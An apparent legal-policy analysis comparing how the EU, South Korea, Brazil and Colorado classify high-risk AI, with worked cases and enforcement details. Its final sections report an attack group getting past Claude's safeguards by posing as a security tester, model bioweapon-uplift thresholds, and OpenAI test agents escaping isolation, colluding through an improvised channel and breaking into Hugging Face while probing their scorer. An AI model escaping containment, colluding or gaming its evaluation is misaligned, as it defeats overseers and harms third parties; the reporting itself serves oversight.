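| Housing | Housing | Lease or purchase of residential property in Colorado |
| Government | An essential government service | Essential government services and public benefits |
| Education, lending, health care, insurance | Covered | Covered |
| Legal services | Covered | Dropped |

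The new technology clause is wider in that the technology need not be AI. A landlord's software that adds up points for income and past evictions by a fixed formula could qualify. The clause is also narrower, because it requires personal data. A program that balances a power grid usually processes no personal data, so it would stay outside the Act even if the legislature added energy to the list. The Act also expressly excludes activities relating to technologies used for cybersecurity and "system reliability".

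The second row probably matters most. Suppose a recruiter reads forty applications, chooses five people to interview, and only then opens a program's ranking, which puts the same five at the top. The ranking might have counted under the 2024 test because it could have changed her mind, but it should not count under the 2026 test because it did not affect the outcome. An outsider cannot easily tell this recruiter from one who copied the ranking, and the Attorney General's rules deal largely with that problem.

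The change in the third row is less of a retreat than it looks. The 2024 Act's phrase "similarly significant effect" required some judgment of how serious a decision was. The 2026 Act drops the phrase for decisions about access and instead excludes "low-stakes or routine" decisions, such as scheduling, as long as they do not materially influence whether someone gets the service. The new test is harder to meet for decisions about price. If a lender's program adds a tenth of a percentage point to a borrower's interest rate, the decision is probably outside the Act because the borrower can still take the loan.

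The changes to the employment and housing entries remove some people from the Act's coverage. A delivery platform that uses a program to accept or reject independent contractors seems to fall outside the employment entry, because no employment relationship is in prospect. The same appears true of a program that allocates beds in a homeless shelter, which neither leases nor sells property. A law firm could use a program to decide which clients to accept without having to give them notice.

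New exclusions cover advertising, search, content moderation and fraud prevention. A program that showed an advert for a well-paid job mainly to men would therefore not be making a consequential decision in Colorado, although the EU's Annex III includes targeted job adverts. A bank's fraud detector that wrongly blocked a customer would also normally be outside the Act, however much trouble it caused the customer.

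### Domains with few deployers left

The Act lists seven domains, but its exemptions leave few companies with new duties in some of them. Most of the Act does not apply to entities covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. These include most hospitals, doctors and health insurers. They only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, plus fuller information when a program decides who gets financial help with medical bills. The Act still covers their decisions about their own staff. Medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees are also exempt. The Act treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to an existing Colorado statute on insurers' use of algorithms.

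In the government domain, the Act may not cover decisions made by state and local governments. It defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado". In October the Colorado Department of Law, which the Attorney General heads, wrote that the Act does not apply to state and local governments, although it encouraged them to comply voluntarily, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). On that view, if a county uses a program to decide which families lose food assistance, the families have no right to a notice or a review under the Act. Using a private contractor would not necessarily give them those rights, because the October draft treated whoever makes the decision as the deployer, even if another company runs the program. If the contractor only supplied a score and the county decided, nobody would owe the families the deployer's duties.

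The department's view is also hard to reconcile with the Act's provisions on education. These let a school subject to federal student privacy law meet the duty of human review through its usual procedures, including "any applicable district complaint or appeal process". The legislature seems to have had school districts in mind, and a school district is normally a form of local government.

### What a rejected applicant gets, and what she loses

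The replacement "omits many of the most controversial elements" of the old Act, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

| Duty | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
| Risk management programme and impact assessments | Deployers | None |
| Reporting discovered discrimination to the Attorney General | Developers and deployers | None |
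| Documentation from developer to deployer | Yes | Yes, including known risks and limits |
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Principal reasons and the system's contribution | The decision and the role of the technology, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of opinions, predictions or scores |
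| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, to the extent commercially reasonable |

If a bank refuses a woman a loan and its program had her income wrong, she can ask the bank to correct the record. She cannot ask it to correct the score itself, so the correction helps her only if the bank then reconsiders. Under the Act's fairly demanding definition of human review, the reviewer must be able to overturn the decision, consider the primary evidence, have training, and "not default to the system output".

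Severity helps determine when a company must offer such a review, but not whether its system is covered. According to Mondaq, the October draft made the size of the harm and the chance of reversing it factors in whether a review is commercially reasonable, alongside cost and the size of the company. It presumed that a review is reasonable where the outcome is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as food, shelter or required medical care. Under the adopted rules, a company that refuses a review because of cost must support its refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

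The August proposal, like the 2024 Act, expressly required deployers to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome. Mondaq reports that the October draft removed this requirement but left the phrase "principal reasons" in several of its examples. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), on the same draft, still told employers to give the principal reasons. Doing so would be sensible, because a letter that says only that a program "contributed" to a rejection gives the applicant nothing to dispute.

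### For and against the replacement

Supporters of the new law can argue that it focuses on what happens when a person is turned down. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as a shift of attention from the technology to the real-world outcomes of AI systems. A rejected applicant gets a letter and can ask for a review, whereas under the old Act much of a company's effort would have gone into internal documents that the applicant never saw.

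Discrimination by a program also remains illegal, since the Act leaves existing anti-discrimination law in place. Courts must divide fault between developer and deployer, though a developer is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised or contracted for. The Act also voids contract terms that shield either side from liability for its own discrimination. A company that sells hiring software, for example, cannot use its contract to make customers pay for discrimination that the company itself caused. The explanation may make lawsuits easier to bring, because a rejected applicant can now learn that a program was involved, what it is called and who made it.

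The case against the change is that people cannot detect discrimination from their own rejection letters. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply for jobs through the same program, which passes 30 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women to a recruiter. Each of the 4,000 rejected women could receive an accurate letter saying that the program ranked her below the cut-off, and none of the letters would show that 500 fewer women than men got through. Someone has to compare the groups, and an impact assessment is the natural place to do it. The new Act does not require a company to make the comparison or to keep the data that would let the Attorney General make it later.

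The 2024 Act might not have caught this either. The deployer would have written its own assessment and shared it only if the Attorney General asked, and the presumption of reasonable care could have made the assessment a formality. But the Attorney General could at least have requested it. The replacement seems better than the 2024 Act at correcting individual mistakes but worse at finding patterns, which was the Act's original purpose.

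National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) distinguishes the law from the frontier-model statutes of California, New York and Illinois. Colorado also has a separate law for companion chatbots. The Chatbot Safety Act, also due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires operators to estimate users' ages, safeguard teenagers against simulated emotional dependence and have a protocol for suicide and self-harm, according to the Colorado Attorney General's page on the two laws, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

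### What counts as material influence

The 2026 Act allows the Attorney General to clarify "materially influence" through presumptions, examples and objective indicators. In August the Colorado Department of Law offered two readings in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) and asked the public to choose between them.

The two standards differed on when an output is too minor to count. Under Standard 1, an output would be too minor only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", even if other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, it would be too minor if it was not a substantial factor, which could be the case when independent information played a significantly larger role. If a college admissions officer relied mostly on grades and essays and a little on a program's score, the college would owe the applicant a notice under Standard 1 but perhaps not under Standard 2. Standard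 2 would have reused the 2024 Act's phrase "substantial factor" with nearly the opposite effect, since under that Act a factor only had to be capable of changing the result.

Both readings came with the same presumption. An output such as a score, ranking or recommendation is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if it meets all of these conditions:

- It concerns the individual about whom someone is deciding.
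- The decision-maker reviews it, or someone uses it to screen the information that the decision-maker sees.
- It is consistent with the final decision.

The two readings differed on how a company could rebut the presumption. Under Standard 1, it would need evidence that the output played almost no part in the decision, such as a record of the decision-maker's judgment made before she saw the score. Under Standard 2, it could show that she had independently analyzed substantial other information that supported the decision, and that she had the authority and knowledge to decide. A conscientious manager would often meet Standard 2 even if the score had changed her decision.

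More than sixty comments arrived by early September, and the draft of 6 October combined the two approaches. According to Mondaq, relevant evidence included whether the decision-maker consulted the output, whether she analysed the primary evidence herself, and whether staff had company guidance to treat the output as authoritative. It also mattered whether the program processed data that a person could not reasonably review. The draft's examples leaned towards the stricter approach. The National Law Review reported that, under the draft, an internal tool that scored candidates for promotion was presumed to influence the choice even if the manager interviewed everyone and read their files.

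Speakers at the public hearing on 26 October disagreed mainly about cases where a program and an independent human reviewer reach the same result. The Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some wanted the test to depend on whether the person relied on the output, while others defended the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that the department should narrow the presumption to the statutory standard. The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules.

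The business objection has some force, because a good program and a careful manager will often reach the same result, and the presumption treats that match as a sign that the program influenced her. But only the company knows how the manager reached her decision, so it makes sense for the company to produce the evidence. The burden of being wrongly covered is also modest now that impact assessments are gone. A company that wants to avoid the duties can have its managers write down a judgment before they open the score, which would be good practice anyway.

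The department adopted final rules on 19 November. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), an output may materially influence a decision under these rules if the decision-maker reviews it, if someone uses it to filter or narrow the information considered, or if it produces the decision without meaningful human involvement. The firm concludes that a program that ranks job applicants may have influenced the choice even if a manager makes it. BCLP's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) makes the same point about the statute, which has no general exception for human review. By contrast, the South Korean official who spoke to 경향신문 said that a hiring tool is not high-impact if the personnel department makes the final decision.

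The adopted rules also state that "financial or lending services" include loan servicing and debt collection, so the Act can cover a program that decides which struggling borrowers are offered a repayment plan. The Attorney General has no express power to add an eighth domain, so covering tenants of commercial property, for example, would require a new statute. But he can interpret the seven domains broadly. A company could challenge the inclusion of loan servicing and debt collection in court, because a borrower who already has a loan is not obviously seeking access to a lending service.

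### The lawsuit and the start date

The rules still needed a formal opinion from the Attorney General and filing with the Secretary of State, and they become final twenty days after publication.

xAI's lawsuit survived the repeal of the law that it originally attacked. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), dated 27 November, reports that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the new Act, and may amend its complaint. Counted from 19 November, that period ends on 17 December. By court order, the Attorney General cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion. If xAI files, the court would therefore have to rule by 18 December for enforcement to be possible when the Act starts to apply on 1 January, which seems very unlikely. xAI may also decide not to file, in which case the order would presumably have nothing left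 to wait for.

The order restrains the Attorney General but does not postpone companies' duties. Since only he can enforce the Act's rules on notices, records and reviews, the practical effect may be much like South Korea's grace period. He has said that he will concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objects that such a statement does not bind him later, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, or else a grace period or staged dates. The department kept 1 January as the start date in its October draft, and the law firms writing after the rules were adopted still gave that date.

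## The four lists applied to the same systems

In early December 2026, South Korea's list was the only one of the four that imposed duties. This comparison treats all four as fully in force, in the versions that existed then: Annex III as amended in July 2026, the Korean Act with the ministry's January guideline, the bill Brazil's Senate passed in 2024, and Colorado's statute with the rules adopted in November. None of the four systems below needs a powerful model.

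### Ranking job applicants for a recruiter

Take again the program that ranks 500 applicants for a recruiter, who reads the top 20 applications and hires one person.

In the EU, the fourth heading of Annex III lists the filtering of job applications. A program that ranks applicants is therefore high-risk, and no exemption applies because ranking people is profiling.

Colorado's Act also covers the program that ranks job applications. The program processes personal data, its output assists a decision about individuals, and employment is a listed domain. The ranking must also be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome. The statute lists "ranking" and "scoring" among the ways an output can do that, and here the ranking determined which 480 applications nobody read. Brazil's list includes recruitment without any condition, and the exemption for tools that do not influence the result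 would not apply.

South Korea is the exception. Its Act names employment, but the guideline counts only fully automated hiring. Some lawyers read the Act more broadly. Littler's *Understanding South Korea's New AI Law*, a note for multinational employers, lists candidate ranking among the technologies the definition may cover. The Act's wording supports that reading, but most Korean firms will presumably follow the guideline. The program is therefore probably not high-impact, unless the ministry or a court finds that it rejected the 480 by itself.

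In the other three texts it is enough that the program influenced the choice. Under the Korean guideline the program has to make it.

### A consumer credit score

A company calculates a score from people's repayment history and sells it to banks, whose loan officers consider it along with income and savings.

A credit-scoring system is high-risk in the EU if it counts as AI, because Annex III lists credit scoring and scoring a person is profiling. The Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, so a scorecard that awards points for each year in the same job, with the points fixed by a committee, would probably fall outside the Act. Colorado's law would cover it, because there the technology only has to process personal data and compute an output that helps someone decide.

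Colorado's Act covers lending and entitles a refused borrower to an explanation. This may change less than it seems to, because federal law already requires lenders to send a notice when they refuse credit. The Act accepts that notice instead of a second letter if it also contains what the Act requires. The lender can meet part of that requirement by briefly stating that it used a covered program and explaining how to get more information.

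It is uncertain whether the Korean Act would treat the score as high-impact. The Act names loan assessments, and the guideline includes certain reviews that AI significantly affects, even if they are not fully automated. A score should therefore qualify if it largely determines the decision, but not if the officer gives it little weight. However, Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* described high-impact AI as fully automated systems in sectors including finance, and reported the government's view that no domestic service yet qualified. Korean lenders were presumably already scoring borrowers with software, so officials seem to have read the entry on loans narrowly.

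In Brazil, the credit score is not high-risk because the Senate's text has no entry for credit. The right to a review under the data protection law would not help the applicant either if a loan officer actually made the decision.

### A water supply that runs itself

A program at a town's waterworks sets the chlorine dose, runs the pumps and opens the valves. No operator approves its actions.

It falls outside Colorado's Act because it uses no personal data and decides nothing about any individual.

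In the EU, a program that runs a waterworks is a safety component under the July 2026 amendments, because too much or too little chlorine would endanger health. None of the exemptions applies, so it is high-risk.

It is also one of the clearest cases in South Korea, where the guideline covers fully automated supply. The only doubt is whether the Act covers a program that controls just the pipes between the waterworks and people's homes, because the Act's entry refers to the production of drinking water.

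The controller is decisive for the operation, as the Brazilian bill requires. Its maker could still argue that an overdose of chlorine does not interrupt the water supply and so fails one part of the bill's two-part condition, but a regulator would probably treat the controller as high-risk.

The controller falls in the Korean class because it has no human operator, while the ranking program falls outside it because a recruiter is involved.

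### Marking school exams

The last program marks essays in the final exams of a secondary school.

Annex III lists the assessment of learning outcomes, so a program that marks essays itself is high-risk, even if it marks only weekly tests. A provider could seek an exemption by having a teacher mark first and using the program only to flag unusual marks. This might still fail, because the exemption does not cover profiling. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that a candidate's written answers are personal data, so a program that evaluates them may well be profiling the candidate.

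The Korean guideline includes exams in primary and secondary schools, even if the marking is not fully automated. A university exam would be outside that entry, though a student might argue that it belongs under the broader entry for judgments about individuals.

Brazil's bill would cover AI used in decisive assessments of students' progress, such as a final exam that determines whether a student passes the year, but not a weekly test that counts for little.

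Colorado's list covers education enrolment and opportunities but has no entry for marking, so a mark matters only if it affects access to something, such as a college place. The statute excludes "classroom personalization" and routine academic administration that does not influence such a decision. The state's Department of Law also considers that the Act does not apply to state and local governments, which would exclude most public schools. A private school that used the program to decide who could enter its final year would probably have to give notice, and could do so through the channels it already uses under federal student privacy law.

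### The results side by side

| System | EU | South Korea | Brazil (bill) | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants for a recruiter | High-risk | Probably not high-impact | High-risk | Covered |
| Consumer credit score | High-risk, if it is AI | High-impact if it significantly affects the loan review | Not high-risk | Covered |
| Fully automated water controller | High-risk | High-impact | Probably high-risk | Not covered |
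| Marks final school exams | High-risk | High-impact | High-risk if the exam is decisive | Covered only where the mark affects access, and probably not in public schools |

The EU's list covers all four systems. Each of the other lists leaves out at least one, and no system is covered by all four lists. If the employer in the first example removed the recruiter and let the program send the rejections and the job offer, all four texts would cover the program.

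Two of the gaps, Brazil's on credit and Colorado's on water, result from deliberate choices by legislators. General laws on discrimination, data and product safety still give people some protection where a list has a gap, but firms don't have the duties that come with the list.

### How the four designs differ

The table uses the texts as they stood in early December 2026.

| | EU | South Korea | Brazil (bill) | Colorado |
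|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas | 8 headings with 25 uses | 10 areas and an open clause | 12 uses | 7 domains |
| Second test | Exempt if one of four conditions holds, but never if it profiles people | Significant impact on, or danger to, life, safety or basic rights | Conditions on half the uses; exemption for tools that do not influence the result | Output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
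| Automation required | None | Full automation for energy, water and hiring; less for some other areas | None in general, but the AI must be decisive for some uses | None |
| Who bears the duties | Mainly the provider; the deployer has fewer | Developers, and firms that supply others with products or services using AI | Developer and applicator | Mainly the deployer; the developer supplies documentation |
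| Who is protected | Anyone the system affects | Mainly "users", who are usually the customers | Anyone the system affects | Consumers, including employees and job applicants |
| Who can change the list | The Commission, within the 8 headings; legislators for a new one | The government, by decree | A network of regulators | The legislature; the Attorney General interprets the domains |
| How fast | Up to six months for objections after the Commission acts | About ten weeks for the current decree, from published draft to force | No fixed period; consultation and impact analysis come first | Two weeks for the 2026 Act, after two years of disagreement |
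| Maximum fine for breaching the list's duties | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 30 million won, for certain breaches only | 2 per cent of revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais per infringement | $20,000 per violation |

The row on protection matters most for the water controller. The Korean Act defines an "affected person" as someone whose life, safety or basic rights an AI product significantly affects, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's guideline on operators' duties (*고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*). But if the town buys the controller from a software firm, Article 34 protects the town as the user, and the residents who drink the water are only affected persons.

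The formal procedure for changing a list is a poor guide to how quickly it can change. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official record of the bill, shows that senators introduced the whole replacement on 1 May and the governor signed it on 14 May, although Colorado's list looks the hardest to change because a new domain needs a statute. The final votes were 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. The Korean government can add an area without a vote. It published its draft decree on 12 November 2025 with 40 days for comments, according to Lee (2025), in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*. The decree took effect with the Act on 22 January without adding an area.

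The Korean ministry can change how the list applies in practice even faster. It issued its guideline on determining high-impact AI on 22 January 2026 and adopted a revised version on 29 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released revised high-impact AI decision guidelines* (2026).

### What a breach could cost

Suppose the seller of the recruiting program has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, of which it earns 500 million reais in Brazil. For breaching the EU's high-risk duties, it could be fined up to €60 million, which is 3 per cent of its turnover. For a small firm, the limit is the lower of the two amounts in the table. The better-known maximum of €35 million or 7 per cent applies to banned practices. If Brazil's bill became law, the seller could be fined up to 10 million reais for each infringement there.

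South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act*. *Korea's New AI Law*, by Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano, lists only three breaches that can lead to a fine: failing to give users advance notice, failing to appoint a local representative, and disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. A firm therefore cannot be fined just for having no risk management plan. The ministry would first have to order it to make one, and the firm would have to ignore the order. APC (2025), a network of digital rights groups, counts weak penalties among the Act's main faults, and the size of the fine supports the complaint. For a large company, bad publicity or the loss of public contracts would matter far more than the fine.

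In Colorado a breach is a deceptive trade practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The total depends on how a court counts violations. If the employer sent none of the 480 unread applicants an explanation, and a court counted each missing explanation as a violation, the limit would be $9.6 million, far more than the Korean maximum.

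A company may never reach that point. Until 2030 the Attorney General must give it 60 days to correct any violation he thinks it can correct, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. A rejected applicant cannot sue over a missing letter. For the first year the legislature gave the Attorney General's department $46,190 to implement the Act, assuming the work would take four-tenths of one full-time post. With so little staff, he will probably depend on complaints and pursue only a few cases.

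### A hiring program and a nuclear plant in one class

Each list sorts systems into two groups. The EU has other tiers, but its high-risk class gives a program that screens job applicants for a shop the same legal status as one that runs a waterworks. In South Korea, a fully automated hiring program and a system that operates a nuclear facility can both be high-impact. The nuclear operator may even have fewer duties under South Korea's AI Act because of the decree's exemptions.

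Legislators took some account of the differences. In the EU, the precautions a provider must take depend on the risk, and the right to an explanation of an individual decision does not cover infrastructure systems, which usually involve no such decisions. The Korean guideline on duties lets a firm explain in detail the results that seriously affect people's rights and give only a general account of minor ones. It also allows constant or occasional human supervision, depending on the risk. Severity thus affects how much a firm must do once its system is in the class. None of these duties apply to a system just outside the class, and that boundary depends on words with no defined scale.

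The EU's exemption refers to a "significant risk of harm", the Korean definition to a "significant impact", and several entries in the Brazilian bill to a "significant risk". Suppose a fault at the waterworks gives 2,000 people stomach cramps for a day, and an error in the ranking program deprives one person of the career she trained for. None of the texts indicates which harm is more significant. Bae, Kim & Lee report that the Korean draft guideline recommended measurements and indicators, but advised firms not to rely on them entirely and set no minimum figure.

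In the EU, South Korea and Colorado, the practical test has often become how much a program contributes to a decision, rather than how large the harm could be. Firms can judge contribution more easily than severity because they know how their staff use the program.

Firms will probably be guessing at the meaning of words like "significant" for several years, because the EU's duties have not begun and Korean firms have asked for very few confirmations. Legislators could fairly reply that courts in many fields give such words meaning case by case, but that works only where there are cases.

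Three of the jurisdictions have also pulled back from their original rules. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems, the Korean ministry narrowed its class of high-impact systems and put off most fines, and Colorado replaced its first Act before anyone had to comply with it.

The official reasons differ, from missing technical standards to the fear of driving companies away. One likely cause is that a list of ordinary uses puts duties on many ordinary organisations. Banks, employers and schools had little reason to follow a debate about AI until the list covered them, and they then raised their concerns with legislators.

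### The case for area lists

Defenders of area lists value their predictability, and the comparison above gives this some support. The area was easy to identify for most of the sixteen answers in the results table. Nearly all the doubts arose at the second step, over whether the loan officer relied on the score, whether the exam was decisive, and whether a chlorine fault met Brazil's double condition. appliedAI's experiment is evidence against predictability, since many of its cases were unclear. A list without further tests would be very predictable, but it would also cover spelling checkers in personnel departments, so legislators add tests that make the list less predictable.

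Lee-Makiyama and colleagues claim, without survey or other data, that Korean businesses gave the AI Basic Act considerable support, partly because they wanted legal certainty. In November 2025, Lee reported industry complaints that the Act would harm competitiveness, while civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent". Neither reaction suggests that the list made its effects clear to everyone.

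The better argument for the lists is that they deal with harms that have already happened. When exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator used a formula to set grades, and it lowered about 39 per cent of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. The government abandoned it within a week of the results. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a self-learning program to select childcare benefit claims for checks, and wrongly demanded money back from tens of thousands of parents. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Neither case needed an advanced model, so a law that covered only the most powerful models would not have applied to either.

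These cases are good evidence that marking and benefits belong on a list, but weaker evidence that the existing lists would have prevented the harm. The English formula used rules written by people, so it might not count as AI under the EU's Act. Colorado's Act excludes activities relating to fraud prevention and, in the Department of Law's view, does not bind government bodies, so an agency there could probably repeat the Dutch mistake without breaching the Act. The EU's Annex III covers decisions to reclaim benefits, and might have helped the Dutch parents if officials had tested the program properly and someone had checked their work.

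Lists of decisions also let legislators give rights to particular people. A bank knows which applicants it refused, so the law can require it to write to them, explain the refusal and have a person review it. This would be much harder under a law that applied only to disasters, because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. These rights are also the part of the original Colorado law that its replacement kept most intact.

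Nobody yet has evidence that the duties attached to these lists reduce unfair rejections or accidents, because hardly any of the duties have been in force long enough. Colorado will provide some, since its Attorney General must report to legislators each January, starting in 2028, on how many actions he has filed and how many firms he has given time to correct a violation. This requirement expires at the start of 2030, so the Act guarantees only two reports. A low number of actions could mean that companies comply or that nobody is checking. Finding out whether the list helps job applicants would mean comparing how employers treated them before and after it applied, which the Act doesn't require.

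## Frontier-model catastrophes tested against the lists

A firm that sells a program for ranking job applicants knows what its customers will do with it and whom it could harm. People who worry about frontier models usually have in mind events such as an engineered disease, or AI agents acting against their developer's instructions. For each of the five situations below, it matters whether a listed area covers the AI, whether anyone has put it on the market or into use, who would have a duty, and when it would begin.

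The test leaves out the separate rules that some of these jurisdictions have for powerful models. Colorado's Act covers none of the five situations, because none is a decision about one person's job, loan or home.

### An AI controller fails in a power network

Suppose a grid operator buys an AI controller that balances supply and demand and disconnects lines when something breaks. On a January night it misreads a faulty sensor and cuts power to two million people for three days. Some who rely on electric heating or medical equipment at home die.

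Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems* lists electricity as one of six kinds of infrastructure in Annex III. The controller is high-risk only if it is a safety component, and until July 2026 it was doubtful that it was one. According to the Act's recitals (European Union, 2024), safety components protect infrastructure directly but are "not necessary" for it to function. A pressure alarm fits that description, but a controller that the grid cannot run without does not, so the more a network depended on its AI, the weaker the case was for classing that AI as high-risk. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 also excluded systems with no direct protective function, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

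Paragraph 1b of Article 6, in force since July, largely removes the problem. Any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety now counts as a safety component, and a long winter blackout clearly endangers people.

The provider would have to manage the risks, test the controller and design it so that a person can step in. If the grid operator had built the controller itself, it would be the provider, because the Act also applies to a company that puts a system into service for its own use. These duties start on 2 December 2027, or later for some older designs and public authorities. The provider would also have to report the blackout, since the Act counts a death as a serious incident.

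South Korea's Act lists energy supply, and its duties already apply. But under the ministry's guideline, a controller that waits for an operator's approval before acting could fall outside the high-impact class. Under Brazil's bill, a failure that both cuts the power and kills people would meet both parts of the condition on infrastructure, though the company's lawyers could still argue about the phrase "in an illicit or abusive manner".

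### Attackers use a general-purpose model against a network

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected suspicious activity that it later traced to a group it called GTG-1002. It described the case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The law firm Paul, Weiss reports in its summary, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, that Anthropic said the Chinese state backed the group. The group tried to get into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation by itself. The attackers had got past its safeguards by pretending to be a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences.

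The account is Anthropic's own, and outsiders cannot easily check the percentage. GTG-1002 was seeking information, and the types of targets Paul, Weiss mentions do not include power or water companies. But a group that wanted to cause a blackout could work in much the same way.

Annex III would not cover the model such a group used. The entry on infrastructure concerns components that help to run a network, and the attackers' model is a tool for breaking into one. Its provider does not sell it for use in a power grid. Paragraph 1b doesn't change this, because it concerns systems whose failure or malfunction would endanger people, and a model that helps an attacker to switch off a substation has worked as its user intended. Even if the failure of its safeguards counted as a malfunction, the model still wouldn't be a component of the network.

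GTG-1002 posed as a security firm. If it had really been one, and had used a product made only for testing clients' defences, that product would normally have been outside the infrastructure entry too, because the recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity.

Under Article 25, a user who gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. But attacking a grid is not a listed purpose, and even if it were, spies would be unlikely to draw up the required technical documentation. Criminal law would apply to the attackers instead, and cybersecurity law to the utility.

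The list gives some protection to high-risk AI systems that come under attack, but none to a network that runs on conventional software. Article 15 requires them to be resilient against attack, so the provider of the AI controller in the first example should already have made it hard for the intruders to tamper with it. Under the July amendments, a controller counts as meeting this requirement if it meets certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products.

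The other two lists give similar results. The Korean definition currently depends on where people use a system, so one could argue that the attackers use the model "in" the supply of energy. The guideline's test of fully automated supply makes this reading very unlikely. Brazil's phrase about an "illicit" manner fits an attack better than an accident, but the entry covers only safety devices in the network itself.

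### A model helps someone make a biological weapon

Anthropic publishes system cards for its major models, describing the tests it ran and the safeguards it chose. The cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a team needs to develop a new one.

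In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not reach CB-2. It called the CB-2 conclusion "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same two conclusions for Claude Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September. It held the CB-2 conclusion for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and gave direct access to that model only to people and organisations it had vetted.

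These are a developer's judgments about its own products. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urged the company to develop new CB-2 tests with outside partners, run more human evaluations and commission independent risk assessments. As far as MCNAIR knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 came from a May 2026 card. The cards also describe what the models could do in tests and don't show that anyone has made a weapon with one.

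Suppose somebody gets past the safeguards of a model with CB-1 capabilities and uses its help to produce and release a known pathogen. The provider has placed the model on the EU market, so the Act applies, and has published its finding about the danger. The model is still not high-risk, because none of the eight areas concerns weapons or biology, the provider doesn't offer it for a listed use, and no product law in Annex I covers a general chat assistant.

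A university that used the same model to mark biology exams would create a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties. The model's ability to help make a pathogen would not affect that classification.

Neither the Korean nor the Brazilian list has an entry that covers a chat assistant explaining how to grow a pathogen, so no one would have had a duty under the lists to prevent the release. Anthropic's safeguards are based on its own policy and on the separate rules for powerful models.

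### A developer's agents break into another company

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the tests in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found a way onto the internet and used login credentials that other people had left exposed there. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

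Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day, and disclosed its own part on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that no human directed the agents' dangerous actions.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they had improvised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer judged their answers. Many had been given impossible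 tasks by mistake. The investigators warned that their data left out a small part of the activity and that they had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read the transcripts.

Annex III has no entry for testing a model's hacking skills, so the list alone would put no duty on OpenAI. The testing also falls outside the Act under Article 2(8), which excludes any research, testing or development activity on an AI system or model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The model behind most of the intrusion was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

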